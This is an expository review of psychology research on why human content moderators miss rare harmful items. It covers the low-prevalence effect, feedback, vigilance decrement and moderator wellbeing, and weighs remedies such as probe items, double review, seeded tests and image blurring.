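A game can show how detection changes across a wider range of frequencies than a laboratory could practically test. It is much weaker evidence of how often a professional would miss something, because a player who overlooks the dynamite loses only a round of a phone game. The game also compares different items, and the rare ones may have been smaller or harder to recognise. Laboratory experiments that show the same kinds of target at different rates find an effect in the same direction, so rarity probably explains a good part of the gap. The 73% figure shouldn't be applied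 to any other job.

The result about individual items matters for moderation because a queue can contain a lot of harm while each kind of harm is very rare. Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms: about 0.5% to 1% of them show cancer, but any one sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. In the worked example, 8.3% of the queue was harmful. If nine of those 900 harmful items were plans for a shooting, such plans would make up 0.08% of the queue, well inside the range where players did worst. Routing suspected violence to a specialist team would help, since these plans would be a larger share of that team's queue, but only if the software recognised the plans as suspected violence.

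### Pooling the experiments

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest meta-analysis so far of laboratory experiments on finding rare targets. It pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did.

They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The minus sign means people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there was no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from everything else. The pooled experiments show the same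 pattern as Fleck and Mitroff's ten volunteers.

The criterion effect varies widely around this average. Caruso and colleagues calculate that in a new experiment it could plausibly fall between −3.50 and −0.10, from an enormous shift to almost none. The average may also be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They also had to leave out more than half of roughly 140 eligible effects because the original publications didn't report enough data. Even so, it would take a great many unpublished failures to reduce an effect this large to zero.

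Expertise made no reliable difference. Some of the experiments tested radiologists or airport security officers, and their criterion shifted much as novices' did. This doesn't prove that expertise has no effect, but it gives a company little reason to hope that experienced reviewers are immune. The kind of picture and the time limit didn't reliably change the effect either, although too few experiments used simple shapes to say much about those.

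Larger drops in prevalence were associated with larger criterion shifts, by about 0.054 for each percentage point. If reviewers behaved the same way, the shift would be only about 0.3 smaller in a queue where 8.3% of items are harmful, as in the worked example, than in one where 2% are. Most of the shift would therefore remain even after filtering. This estimate is rough at best, because most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few tested anything above 10% or below 1%.

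### When people start seeing more of it

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widened a category as its members became rare. They showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% over the course of the experiment, people began to call some of the in-between dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposals for scientific experiments were unethical.

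Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found one reason for the contradiction. In many of the experiments on rare targets, people were told after each answer whether they were right, but in Levari's experiment with the dots they weren't. Lyu and colleagues had people judge 600 dots with this feedback and 600 without it. In each set, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. In the results from 51 people, the drop made them stricter about what counted as blue when they had feedback and more generous when they didn't. Their sensitivity stayed about the same.

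Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady and use whatever information they have. Without feedback, people notice that they are pressing "blue" less often than before and suspect that they have become too strict, so they become more willing to press it. With feedback, they see that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, because nearly all the dots are purple, so they become less willing to press "blue". Neither reaction involves a change in how the dots look to them.

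This experiment is also relevant to the argument about hasty key presses. With feedback, people sometimes rejected even the most obviously blue dots once blue dots were rare, and they could have pressed the wrong key by accident. But people who started with the part without feedback didn't reject those dots in that part, although blue dots were just as rare and the key presses just as repetitive.

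A second experiment tested 48 people on shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Those who began without feedback widened the category as before, but those who had just finished the part with feedback did not widen it, and seemed to keep the strict standard they had learned there. Reviewers trained on a realistic stream of mostly harmless items, with the right answer after each one, might well stay just as strict on the job.

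Both of those experiments showed people one thing at a time. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested a search, in which people looked for a letter T among Ls. Cox, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, compared blocks with a T in 80% of displays and blocks with a T in 20%. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of them and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people without feedback also changed when Ts were rare, but they loosened their standard for reporting a T, which raised more false alarms and did not reliably change their misses.

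Other experiments without feedback have mostly found no shift in either direction. In Growns and Kukucka (2021), fingerprint examiners matching prints showed a clear low-prevalence effect with feedback and no effect of prevalence without it. Song and Wolfe (2024) found much the same with road hazards, as did Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) with novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells. Concept change seems to occur most readily when people sort single items that vary along a smooth scale, and less readily when they have to find something or when the task has a fairly definite right answer.

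### What reviewers find out about their mistakes

Content moderators get little feedback, because threats they wrongly clear tend to stay hidden and they may never hear about the few that surface. Lyu and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable in most real screening jobs, since anyone with the information to give perfect feedback wouldn't need the screener.

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about 0.97 larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer than in those that gave none, and they warn that laboratory experiments with such feedback may overstate the problem in real jobs. But the shift averaged 1.80 across all the experiments, so it was still at least roughly 0.8 in those without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their volunteers without a correction key still went from missing 10% of tools to missing 31%.

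The likely reason is that Fleck and Mitroff announced the prevalence on screen before every set of 200 displays. Feedback seems to work mainly by showing people how rare targets are, and an announcement does this faster. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) found that even small differences in the opening instructions greatly affected searches without feedback. Even without an announcement, a moderator who has spent a month reading flagged conversations, nearly all of them fiction or dark jokes, has a fair idea of how rare real threats are, and probably hears it from colleagues as well.

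The feedback that moderators do get may be lopsided, because successful appeals reveal wrongful removals but not misses. Schwark and colleagues (2012) told people they had missed more targets than they really had, which made them readier to say a target was present. Hearing often about wrongful removals but rarely about misses might have the opposite effect on reviewers. This is a guess, because the effects of delayed or partial feedback on finding rare targets were still unknown when Lyu and colleagues wrote, and Caruso and colleagues found only one publication in which people received summaries after each block of trials.

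Moderation seems most like a search by people who know that targets are rare and get no feedback. The experiments closest to those conditions suggest that when harm is rare, reviewers will miss a larger share of it, though the increase will probably be smaller than in experiments with constant feedback. Reviewers who grade single ambiguous posts and have little idea how common violations are may instead start to see violations in posts they would once have passed. The same reviewer could do both, flagging more borderline jokes but still stopping too soon when reading long conversations.

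### Emails, and almost nothing on posts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pictures. No published experiment seems to have varied the share of harmful posts or chatbot conversations shown to moderators and counted what they missed. In the closest test, *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 email interactions, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, as in the luggage game. At 1%, each person saw only three attacks, so the experiment measures the group's miss rate better than any individual's.

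Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which the better automation becomes at stopping attacks, the more likely people are to miss the ones that remain. This only partly applies to moderation, because an email filter passes on only the attacks it didn't recognise, while a moderation filter concentrates harmful content in the reviewers' queue. But if the software also deletes the blatant cases, harmful content becomes rarer in the queue and the reviewers' situation becomes more like the email reader's.

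Most research on phishing (fraudulent emails that try to get people to hand over passwords or money) can't show how well people find rare targets. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* used twenty phishing emails and twenty genuine ones. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* also used equal numbers. It acknowledges that real inboxes contain far fewer phishing emails, but explains that a realistic rate would require participants to read many more emails. If 1% of the emails were phishing, a participant would have to read 2,000 emails to see twenty phishing ones, which would take almost 17 hours at half a minute each. The participants also knew what the study was about and had no time limit, so they were probably more alert than someone hurrying through an inbox.

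Judging the research proposals in Levari's experiments is arguably closer to a moderator's work than reading the emails is, since people had to decide whether each proposal broke a somewhat vague standard. Making unethical proposals rare led people to condemn more proposals. The email task depends on noticing that something is odd, whereas people reviewing the proposals only had to judge what was put in front of them. Content review involves both noticing and judging, and how the two effects of rarity combine in a real queue remains untested.

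## Experiments on reducing misses of rare targets

A remedy for missed rare targets can make people accept weaker evidence or search for longer. It can also raise their sensitivity, which is better because it doesn't add false alarms.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to reduce misses by volunteers searching simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives. Without any of these changes, the volunteers missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and over 40% when 2% did. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, count seven changes to the task, nearly all of which failed. Wolfe and colleagues had people search in pairs and made them answer more slowly. They also mixed types of target that appeared at different rates, put several targets in one image, and added frequent targets, hoping people would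 then find the rare ones too.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports one case in which frequent targets helped people find rare ones. When the target was any tool, people found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared 44% of the time did not help people find a gun that appeared 1% of the time.

Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the clear success. Each person searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Ten times during the search, Wolfe and colleagues inserted a burst of 40 bags, half of them with a target, and told people after each bag whether they were right. The volunteers' miss rate was no higher in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had only moved the criterion. In the worked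 example, a move like that added about two false alarms for each extra catch. Later tests, including one on new airport officers, found that bursts raised sensitivity too.

Feedback after every answer generally makes people less willing to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback helped here because people who get it only during the bursts use the bursts to judge how common targets are. According to Chen and Howe, this impression fades within a few dozen items, so a single burst at the start of a shift would do little to reduce misses.

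### Scattering the extra targets

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets have to come in bursts. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student did this once with no remedy and once with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. About half the students got the extra displays in one block, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students got "probes", extra displays that all contained a T and were scattered among the ordinary ones. Students found significantly more of the ordinary Ts with either remedy, and neither was reliably better. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

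Two later experiments used two targets, a T and an O, and each appeared in 10% of the 150 ordinary displays. One letter appeared in 80% of the 50 probes and the other in 20%. The table shows the miss rates on the ordinary displays.

| Students and target | Misses without probes | Misses with probes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 students, both letters | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| 81 students, both letters | 31.3% | 25.6% |
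| The same 81, letter in 80% of probes | 29.5% | 21.1% |
| The same 81, letter in 20% of probes | 33.1% | 30.1% (not a reliable change) |

In another experiment, 160 students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes. This is a serious limit for a moderation team, because practice on bomb threats may not help anyone notice stalking. However, the letters were deliberately unlike each other, and the 2007 bursts worked even though their guns and knives differed from those in the ordinary bags. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples of weapons would make people better at finding weapons in general.

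The researchers suspect that the probes raised sensitivity, because misses fell and false alarms didn't rise. But false alarms were so rare that the researchers couldn't calculate d′. If the 81 students had only moved their criterion, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.5%, which is easy to overlook. Eye tracking of the 32 students gives better evidence. With probes, they looked at no more letters before giving up, but they looked earlier at letters resembling the common probe. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. So they searched in a better order, which is a real improvement if the probes resemble the harmful content that turns up.

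Feedback on the probes wasn't essential. Some of the 81 students got none, and they still improved at finding the letter that the probes usually contained. The improvement seems to come mostly from seeing more targets. But all of these students were looking for things that appeared in 10% of displays, and a planned shooting is far rarer than that in any queue.

Becker and colleagues also review remedies that have failed. Showing people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at didn't help. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect of rarity, but it also made them pick something in every display that had no target. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect of rarity returned. A reviewer who had to mark the most worrying line of each conversation might likewise find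 the right line and then dismiss it as a joke.

### Making people try harder

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested remedies that add no items. In each of five experiments, people judged 500 pictures, 20 of which contained a target, and each group had 20 people. Most of the experiments used mammograms, and none of the participants had medical training.

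In the first experiment, Kunar and colleagues told one group after each block that most people missed 20% of cancers and that its members were missing about 40%, regardless of their actual results. This group missed far fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised many more false alarms, with differences of 1.6 and 1.3 standard deviations. Its criterion shifted, but its d′ didn't reliably change. The researchers told another group that it was doing better than average. Its members reported the most motivation but did no better than the group without feedback.

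Kunar and colleagues then told people that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. False alarms rose anyway, and misses didn't reliably fall. A company couldn't keep up such a deception for long because reviewers would compare their scores, but it could truthfully tell them what they had missed on test items.

Signing a pledge to search carefully had mixed results. In a letter search, people who signed missed fewer targets and had a higher d′, with no reliable change in false alarms. But unlike the others, they had also read a statement about why rare targets matter in cancer screening and airport security, so the signature may not have caused the improvement. With mammograms, the pledge and the statement made no difference.

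In the last experiment, all participants read a passage about breast screening, and one version stressed that careful searching might help save lives. People who read that version missed fewer cancers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Their criterion shifted, but neither their d′ nor their false alarms reliably changed. With only 20 people in each group, a modest rise in false alarms could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also can't show whether the message would still work on moderators who had heard it every week for a year.

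Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same reward. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger effect.

A company could also choose reviewers who are better at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. Students who scored well on the measures found more targets without raising more false alarms, which suggests higher sensitivity. The best single predictor was performance on the same search when half the displays contained targets. That test used only 54 displays, after some practice. The better searchers were also slower, so a team of them would review fewer items in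 the same time. The study used letters on a screen, so a company would need its own test made of posts or conversations.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of harmful items would together miss 9% (30% of 30%) if their mistakes were unrelated and either one could flag an item alone. In the worked example's queue, misses would fall from 270 to 81. False alarms would rise from 7% to 13.5% of the harmless items, because either reviewer can raise one. A single reviewer of the same ability who relaxed their criterion enough to catch 91% of harmful items would raise false alarms on about 25% of the harmless ones. The pair is therefore more sensitive than either reviewer alone, with a d′ of about 2.4 instead of 2.

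A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same items. Suppose, as before, that each reviewer misses 10% of 600 blatant items and 70% of 300 borderline ones, or 30% overall. Even if their mistakes are unrelated within each kind, both reviewers miss 6 of the blatant items and 147 of the borderline ones. That is 17% of the 900 items, nearly twice the 9% you get by multiplying 30% by 30%.

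How much two people's mistakes overlap probably depends on the task. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, found that most misses in simple but challenging searches are random and have little to do with the particular picture. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe searches for a T among Ls in which missing a target once hardly changed a person's chance of missing it in the same display again. A second look should help a great deal with random misses like these, but much less when a threat is in slang that neither reviewer knows.

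Pairing reviewers helped less in the 2007 baggage experiment than the randomness of those errors would suggest. According to Chen and Howe, pairs missed no fewer targets than their better member would have alone, and when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues nevertheless count that experiment as a success for double review, along with one from 2021 in which double reading reduced misses. Both accounts could be right if pairs did better than the average person but no better than their better member.

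People may also put in less effort when they know that someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared about 20 people who inspected mammogram-like images alone with 40 who worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first person's marks, neither reduced their effort, and pairs found more targets than people working alone but raised more false alarms. In a separate experiment, the second person could see the marks and searched for significantly less time, but pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

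Cymek also describes an earlier experiment on checking documents. When a very reliable person had checked a document first, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. A moderation team would therefore do better to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. Sending only dismissed items for a second look saves work but reveals that verdict, unless the team mixes in some items that the first reviewer judged harmful.

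Chen and Howe compared double review with adding extra targets, keeping the number of displays per person the same. In one arrangement, two people searched each display and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each display and used the time saved to search extra displays that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The extra targets led to more hits and probably more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity over double review. People also took longer to clear a display, at 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5 seconds under double review. Chen and Howe had hoped to test the method in a clinical trial but decided they couldn't recommend it.

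### Test items in a real queue

Airports already use something close to scattered probes. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a traveller's real bag. When the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Supervisors use the results to monitor individual screeners, and those who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training.

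Becker and colleagues cite research that found that threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and that screeners considered their work more engaging. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check how much of the gain came from the tests because the performance data are classified.

The same idea would let a moderation team measure its reviewers' misses with fairly little effort. The team would secretly place known harmful items, called seeded test items, among real work, so nobody would have to search thousands of dismissed items for mistakes. A reviewer who misses 15 of 50 tests has a measured miss rate of 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 43%. That is precise enough to identify someone in serious difficulty but not to rank two competent reviewers. If twenty reviewers each took 50 tests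 and missed 30% on average, the 95% range for the team's miss rate would be about 27% to 33%.

A company could make tests for reviewers from old confirmed cases, with the names and places changed. Software would have to intercept the reviewer's verdict on a test before anyone closed an account or called the police. Conversations are harder to reuse than photographs because they need a believable account history. The company could also send some tests through the service as ordinary messages, to measure how many get past both the filter and the reviewer.

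Old confirmed cases are probably easier to spot than the ones reviewers miss, because someone already caught them, so a miss rate measured with them will be too low. Harmful cases that a reviewer initially dismissed make better tests, although a company may have very few of them.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If the library holds 200 items and each reviewer sees 50 a month, repeats begin by the fifth month, and reviewers will probably have discussed the memorable ones long before that. Someone who recognises tests can score very well and still miss real threats. Comparing scores on new and repeated tests would expose this problem. A reviewer who catches 95% of the repeats and 70% of the new ones is relying on memory.

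Keeping the existence of the tests secret seems less important. Chen and Howe told people that they had added fake targets, and why, and people still became more willing to report targets. But the fake targets looked exactly like the real ones, which is much harder to achieve with fake conversations.

When a harm is very rare, adding test cases can also lead reviewers to take real cases less seriously. If a queue contains nine real plans for a shooting and the company adds 100 fake ones, 92% of the plans that reviewers see are tests. A reviewer who assumes that any such plan is a test will usually be right. They may still flag it to protect their score, but without the urgency that a real plan needs.

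### What the remedies cost per shift

Suppose a reviewer handles 300 flagged items in a shift and 25 of them are harmful, about the same proportion as in the worked example. The table applies the experiments' ratios to that shift.

| Remedy | Ratio of extra to ordinary items | Extra items per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts, as in 2007 | 400 to 1,000 | 120 |
| Scattered probes for one kind of target | 50 to 250 | 60 |
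| Scattered probes for two kinds of target | 50 to 150 | 100 |
| Chen and Howe's extra targets | 5 to 7 | about 215 |
| Second review of every item | 1 to 1 | 300 |
| Second review of dismissed items only | about 0.88 to 1 | about 265 |
| Test items for measurement only | 50 a month | 2 or 3 |
| Pledges, stressed importance or false feedback | None | 0 |

Some remedies also slow people down. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students took about 8% longer to clear an ordinary display when they were also given extra displays. Over a shift, the added time would be enough to review about 20 more items.

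Signal detection theory allows a rough comparison between adding tests and adding a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad and catches 42% of the 25 harmful items in a set of 300. Adding 60 convincing harmful tests would raise the prevalence they see from 8% to 24%. If they adjusted fully, they would catch about six more of the 25 harmful items and raise about 12 more false alarms. A second reviewer with the same strict criterion and unrelated mistakes would also add about six catches, with only about four more false alarms, but would have to review all 300 items, while the tests add only 60 reviews. On these optimistic assumptions, the second reviewer is the better choice only if avoiding one false alarm is worth the time it takes to review about 30 items.

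## Experiments and field data on reviewer fatigue

Reviewers may do worse on the last item of a shift than on the first, which the comparison of remedies did not account for. People use the word "fatigue" for at least three ways this could happen: reviewers may detect less the longer they work, disturbing material may harm them, or they may get used to dismissing flags because so many earlier ones were false. A break might restore attention, but it won't cure trauma or make the filter more precise.

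### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signs of German submarines as their patrols went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his main experiment in 1948. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step every second. They had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements.

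*Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If moderators' detection declined in the same way, it would stay at the lower level for most of an unbroken shift, and their morning and afternoon detection rates would differ little.

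A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Some of Mackworth's other volunteers were waiting for a telephone message while they watched. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after an hour, when they were urged over the telephone to try harder.

### Running out of attention or letting it wander

One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that watching for something uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the brain can restore it. Another is that the capacity is still there but the task is so dull that attention drifts. Both explain why misses rise over time and why breaks help.

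Explanations for why vigilance declines over time differ on what should happen when the task gets harder. If people are running out of capacity, a harder task should make the decline steeper. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which it did. It also cites experiments in which more varied or engaging tasks improved performance, and one in which people reported more mind-wandering as time went on. In another, performance declined under a light or heavy mental load but not a moderate one, although a later experiment didn't find the same pattern.

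Motivation is a better test of whether people run out of attention, since a phone call can't restore attention that has been used up. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest made performance decline less and attention drift less. This is fairly strong evidence against simple depletion, though people may manage a short effort even when they are tired. Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards during a session helped only briefly. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the evidence.

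Giving people an extra task doesn't reliably relieve boredom. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) asked some volunteers to respond to occasional red circles while they watched for other events. The extra task didn't reduce misses when the events were rare, and it increased misses when the events were common. A moderation team would probably do better to vary the real work than to add unrelated tasks.

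### Stricter, or less able?

Detection can fall because people become less able to tell targets from non-targets (a lower d′) or less willing to report a target (a higher criterion). Since 1963, researchers have disagreed about which explanation is correct, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*.

In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile the results. Some of his volunteers listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others had to remember the usual tone and listen for a slightly louder one. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits fell over time in every version, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when volunteers had to compare sounds with a remembered tone at the faster rate. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell in many other kinds of task. Across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies,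 the average standardised effect was 0.73.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these falls might result from how sensitivity is calculated. People in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that a false-alarm rate that starts near zero can barely fall, so a stricter criterion looks like lost sensitivity. If someone's hit rate drops from 84% to 50% with no false alarms in either period, the formula for d′ gives a fall of 1, even if the person only started requiring more evidence before responding.

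Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included some animals without four legs to tempt people into false alarms. When they analyzed only the responses to these animals and the real targets, the criterion had risen but sensitivity hadn't fallen. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) replicated the result with corrected signal detection measures but not with the traditional ones. Klein and Feltmate also complain that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research.

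A newer method, which doesn't rely on d′ alone, is to vary how obvious the target is and plot how often people report it. This gives an S-shaped curve, which flattens if people become less sensitive and shifts sideways if they become stricter. If their attention sometimes lapses completely, the top of the curve drops because they miss even the most obvious targets. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found all three changes in 99 young adults.

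McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, repeated the approach with 356 people. They used visual noise and 40 displays a minute to make a loss of sensitivity as likely as possible. People became stricter and lapsed more often, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and concluded that the loss of sensitivity it reported came from a badly specified statistical model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task.

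Some evidence still points the other way. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, from August 2026, reports that d′ fell by about 1.1 standard deviations over 18 minutes in people without feedback, and by 0.4 in people who received it periodically. But the study calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, the measure that Thomson and colleagues dispute.

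Tired reviewers are probably about as good as before at telling a threat from a joke when they are paying attention. But they want more evidence before they flag a threat, and some of the time they aren't really reading. Reminding them how serious a miss is might correct the first problem but would do less for the second. Blatant test items can help a company detect inattention, because a reviewer who catches obvious threats at the start of a shift and misses them two hours later has probably stopped paying attention.

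### From watching a clock to clearing a queue

In vigilance experiments, people tend to perform worse when targets are rare, events come quickly or they have to judge from memory. Harmful items are often rare in a moderation queue, but the pace varies a great deal. A 1977 review linked loss of sensitivity to tasks that combined events 2.5 seconds apart or less with comparisons from memory. A moderator who clears a photograph every three seconds is close to that speed, while one who handles 300 items in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. Moderators compare posts with memorised rules, but they can look up a rule, which Parasuraman's listeners couldn't do with a tone.

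The biggest difference between Mackworth's clock test and moderation is that a post stays on the screen. People who glanced away from the clock at the wrong second missed the target for good, but a moderator whose mind wanders can reread the post. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signals stay in view, according to Klein and Feltmate. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people do better when they control the pace. For both reasons, the clock test probably overstates how much detection declines when reviewers work through a queue at their own speed.

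Requiring a decision on every item gives reviewers only limited protection against fatigue. Parasuraman's listeners had to rate every sound, but they still correctly detected fewer targets as the task went on. A moderator who has stopped reading can still press "harmless", and the record will look the same as if they had decided carefully.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used a task closer to a reviewer's judgement. They asked participants to imagine being cybersecurity officers and showed them four numbers every 1.5 seconds. Higher numbers made an attack more likely, but the ranges overlapped, so participants had to estimate the average. One display in five represented an attack.

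The hit rate of the 180 people in the analysis fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, which could easily be chance. Using a model, the researchers estimated that lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays while people got better at estimating the averages, so the two changes partly cancelled out. The experiment shows that a decline isn't inevitable even at a very fast pace, but a 12-minute session provides little evidence about the sixth hour of a shift.

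Some longer sessions have also shown no decline. In a two-hour experiment by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 48 men monitored a simulated air traffic control display for occasional changes. Their performance did not decline with four or eight targets on the screen, although the men were slower to notice changes when there were 16.

Evidence from professional work is also mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose sensitivity to signs of cancer didn't decrease over time. They suggest that the high stakes may have helped, but it may also matter that the images stay in view, as posts do. The result concerns sensitivity, so it fits the newer laboratory findings. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite studies in which detection declined in realistic automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. In much of that work, as in the clock test,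 people have only a short time to notice something.

Attention also varies with the body clock, and it suffers especially when people who naturally stay up late work outside their best hours. Reviewers on a night shift might therefore have a higher miss rate from the first item, before the work has tired them.

A company can measure both effects by recording when each reviewer sees a seeded test item, but it needs a lot of tests. Suppose twenty reviewers each see 50 test items in a month, half of the items in the first half of a shift, and miss about 30%. The company would then know the difference in miss rate between the two halves only to within about six percentage points. If the real rise were three points, the company would need several months of results to be reasonably sure of it.

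### What the work does to moderators

Even services with extensive automation can leave a lot of disturbing material to people. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, cite a 2024 transparency report in which X said it had removed over two million hateful posts, 99.75% of which required human moderators. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, describe moderators who worked under volume quotas like those in a call centre and found constant accuracy checks just as stressful. Reviewing a queue is easier than a clock test because reviewers have control over their pace, and a quota takes away some of that control.

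The journalist Casey Newton interviewed more than 100 moderators and reported that a significant number had developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that many others had lasting depression, anxiety or insomnia. A counsellor at a site in Austin, Texas, where five counsellors supported about 450 moderators, said the job could cause a form of PTSD. Moderators who have suffered may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so the interviews can't show how common these conditions are, and Das and colleagues say that nobody knows.

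It isn't clear how this harm affects miss rates. Hemmerich and colleagues write that people with PTSD may see threats in innocuous things, while depression can dull a person's responses to their surroundings. If moderators are affected in the same ways, trauma might lead to more false alarms and depression to more misses. An average for the whole team could hide both effects. Park and colleagues also note that the strain leads some moderators to quit, and a company that keeps replacing people will have more beginners reviewing its queue.

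### Blurring pictures and softening words

Das and colleagues tested whether moderators could see less of a disturbing image and still judge it correctly. They paid online workers to judge nine images each from a set of 180, split equally among sexual, violent and safe images. Some workers saw the originals, while others saw blurred versions that they either couldn't change or could partly or fully reveal. The table compares accuracy in sorting the blurred images with accuracy on the originals.

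| Version of the image | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Strong blur, click to reveal a small area | −1.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal a small area | +0.4 (not statistically significant) |

The adjustable blurs reduced the emotional impact without making people significantly less accurate, and Das and colleagues recommend them. But two-thirds of the images were sexual or violent, so the workers had good reason to look under the blur. When nearly every image is harmless, a hurried moderator may not check under the blur and could miss a small weapon. The experiment was also far too short to show whether blurring keeps people accurate over months by sparing them distress.

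Google's moderators have tried similar tools on real review queues. In a 2019 study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, which Das and colleagues summarise, viewing images in greyscale improved moderators' mood, and they still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively. Blurring irritated them, even though they could see the original by moving the mouse over it. Having to uncover images all day is a bigger nuisance than uncovering nine.

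Text is harder to soften because the harm is in the meaning. Park and colleagues built a system that covers the name of the group under attack and rewrites offensive phrases in milder words. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original. The researchers divided 80 people into four groups and had them moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site, with different parts of the system switched on.

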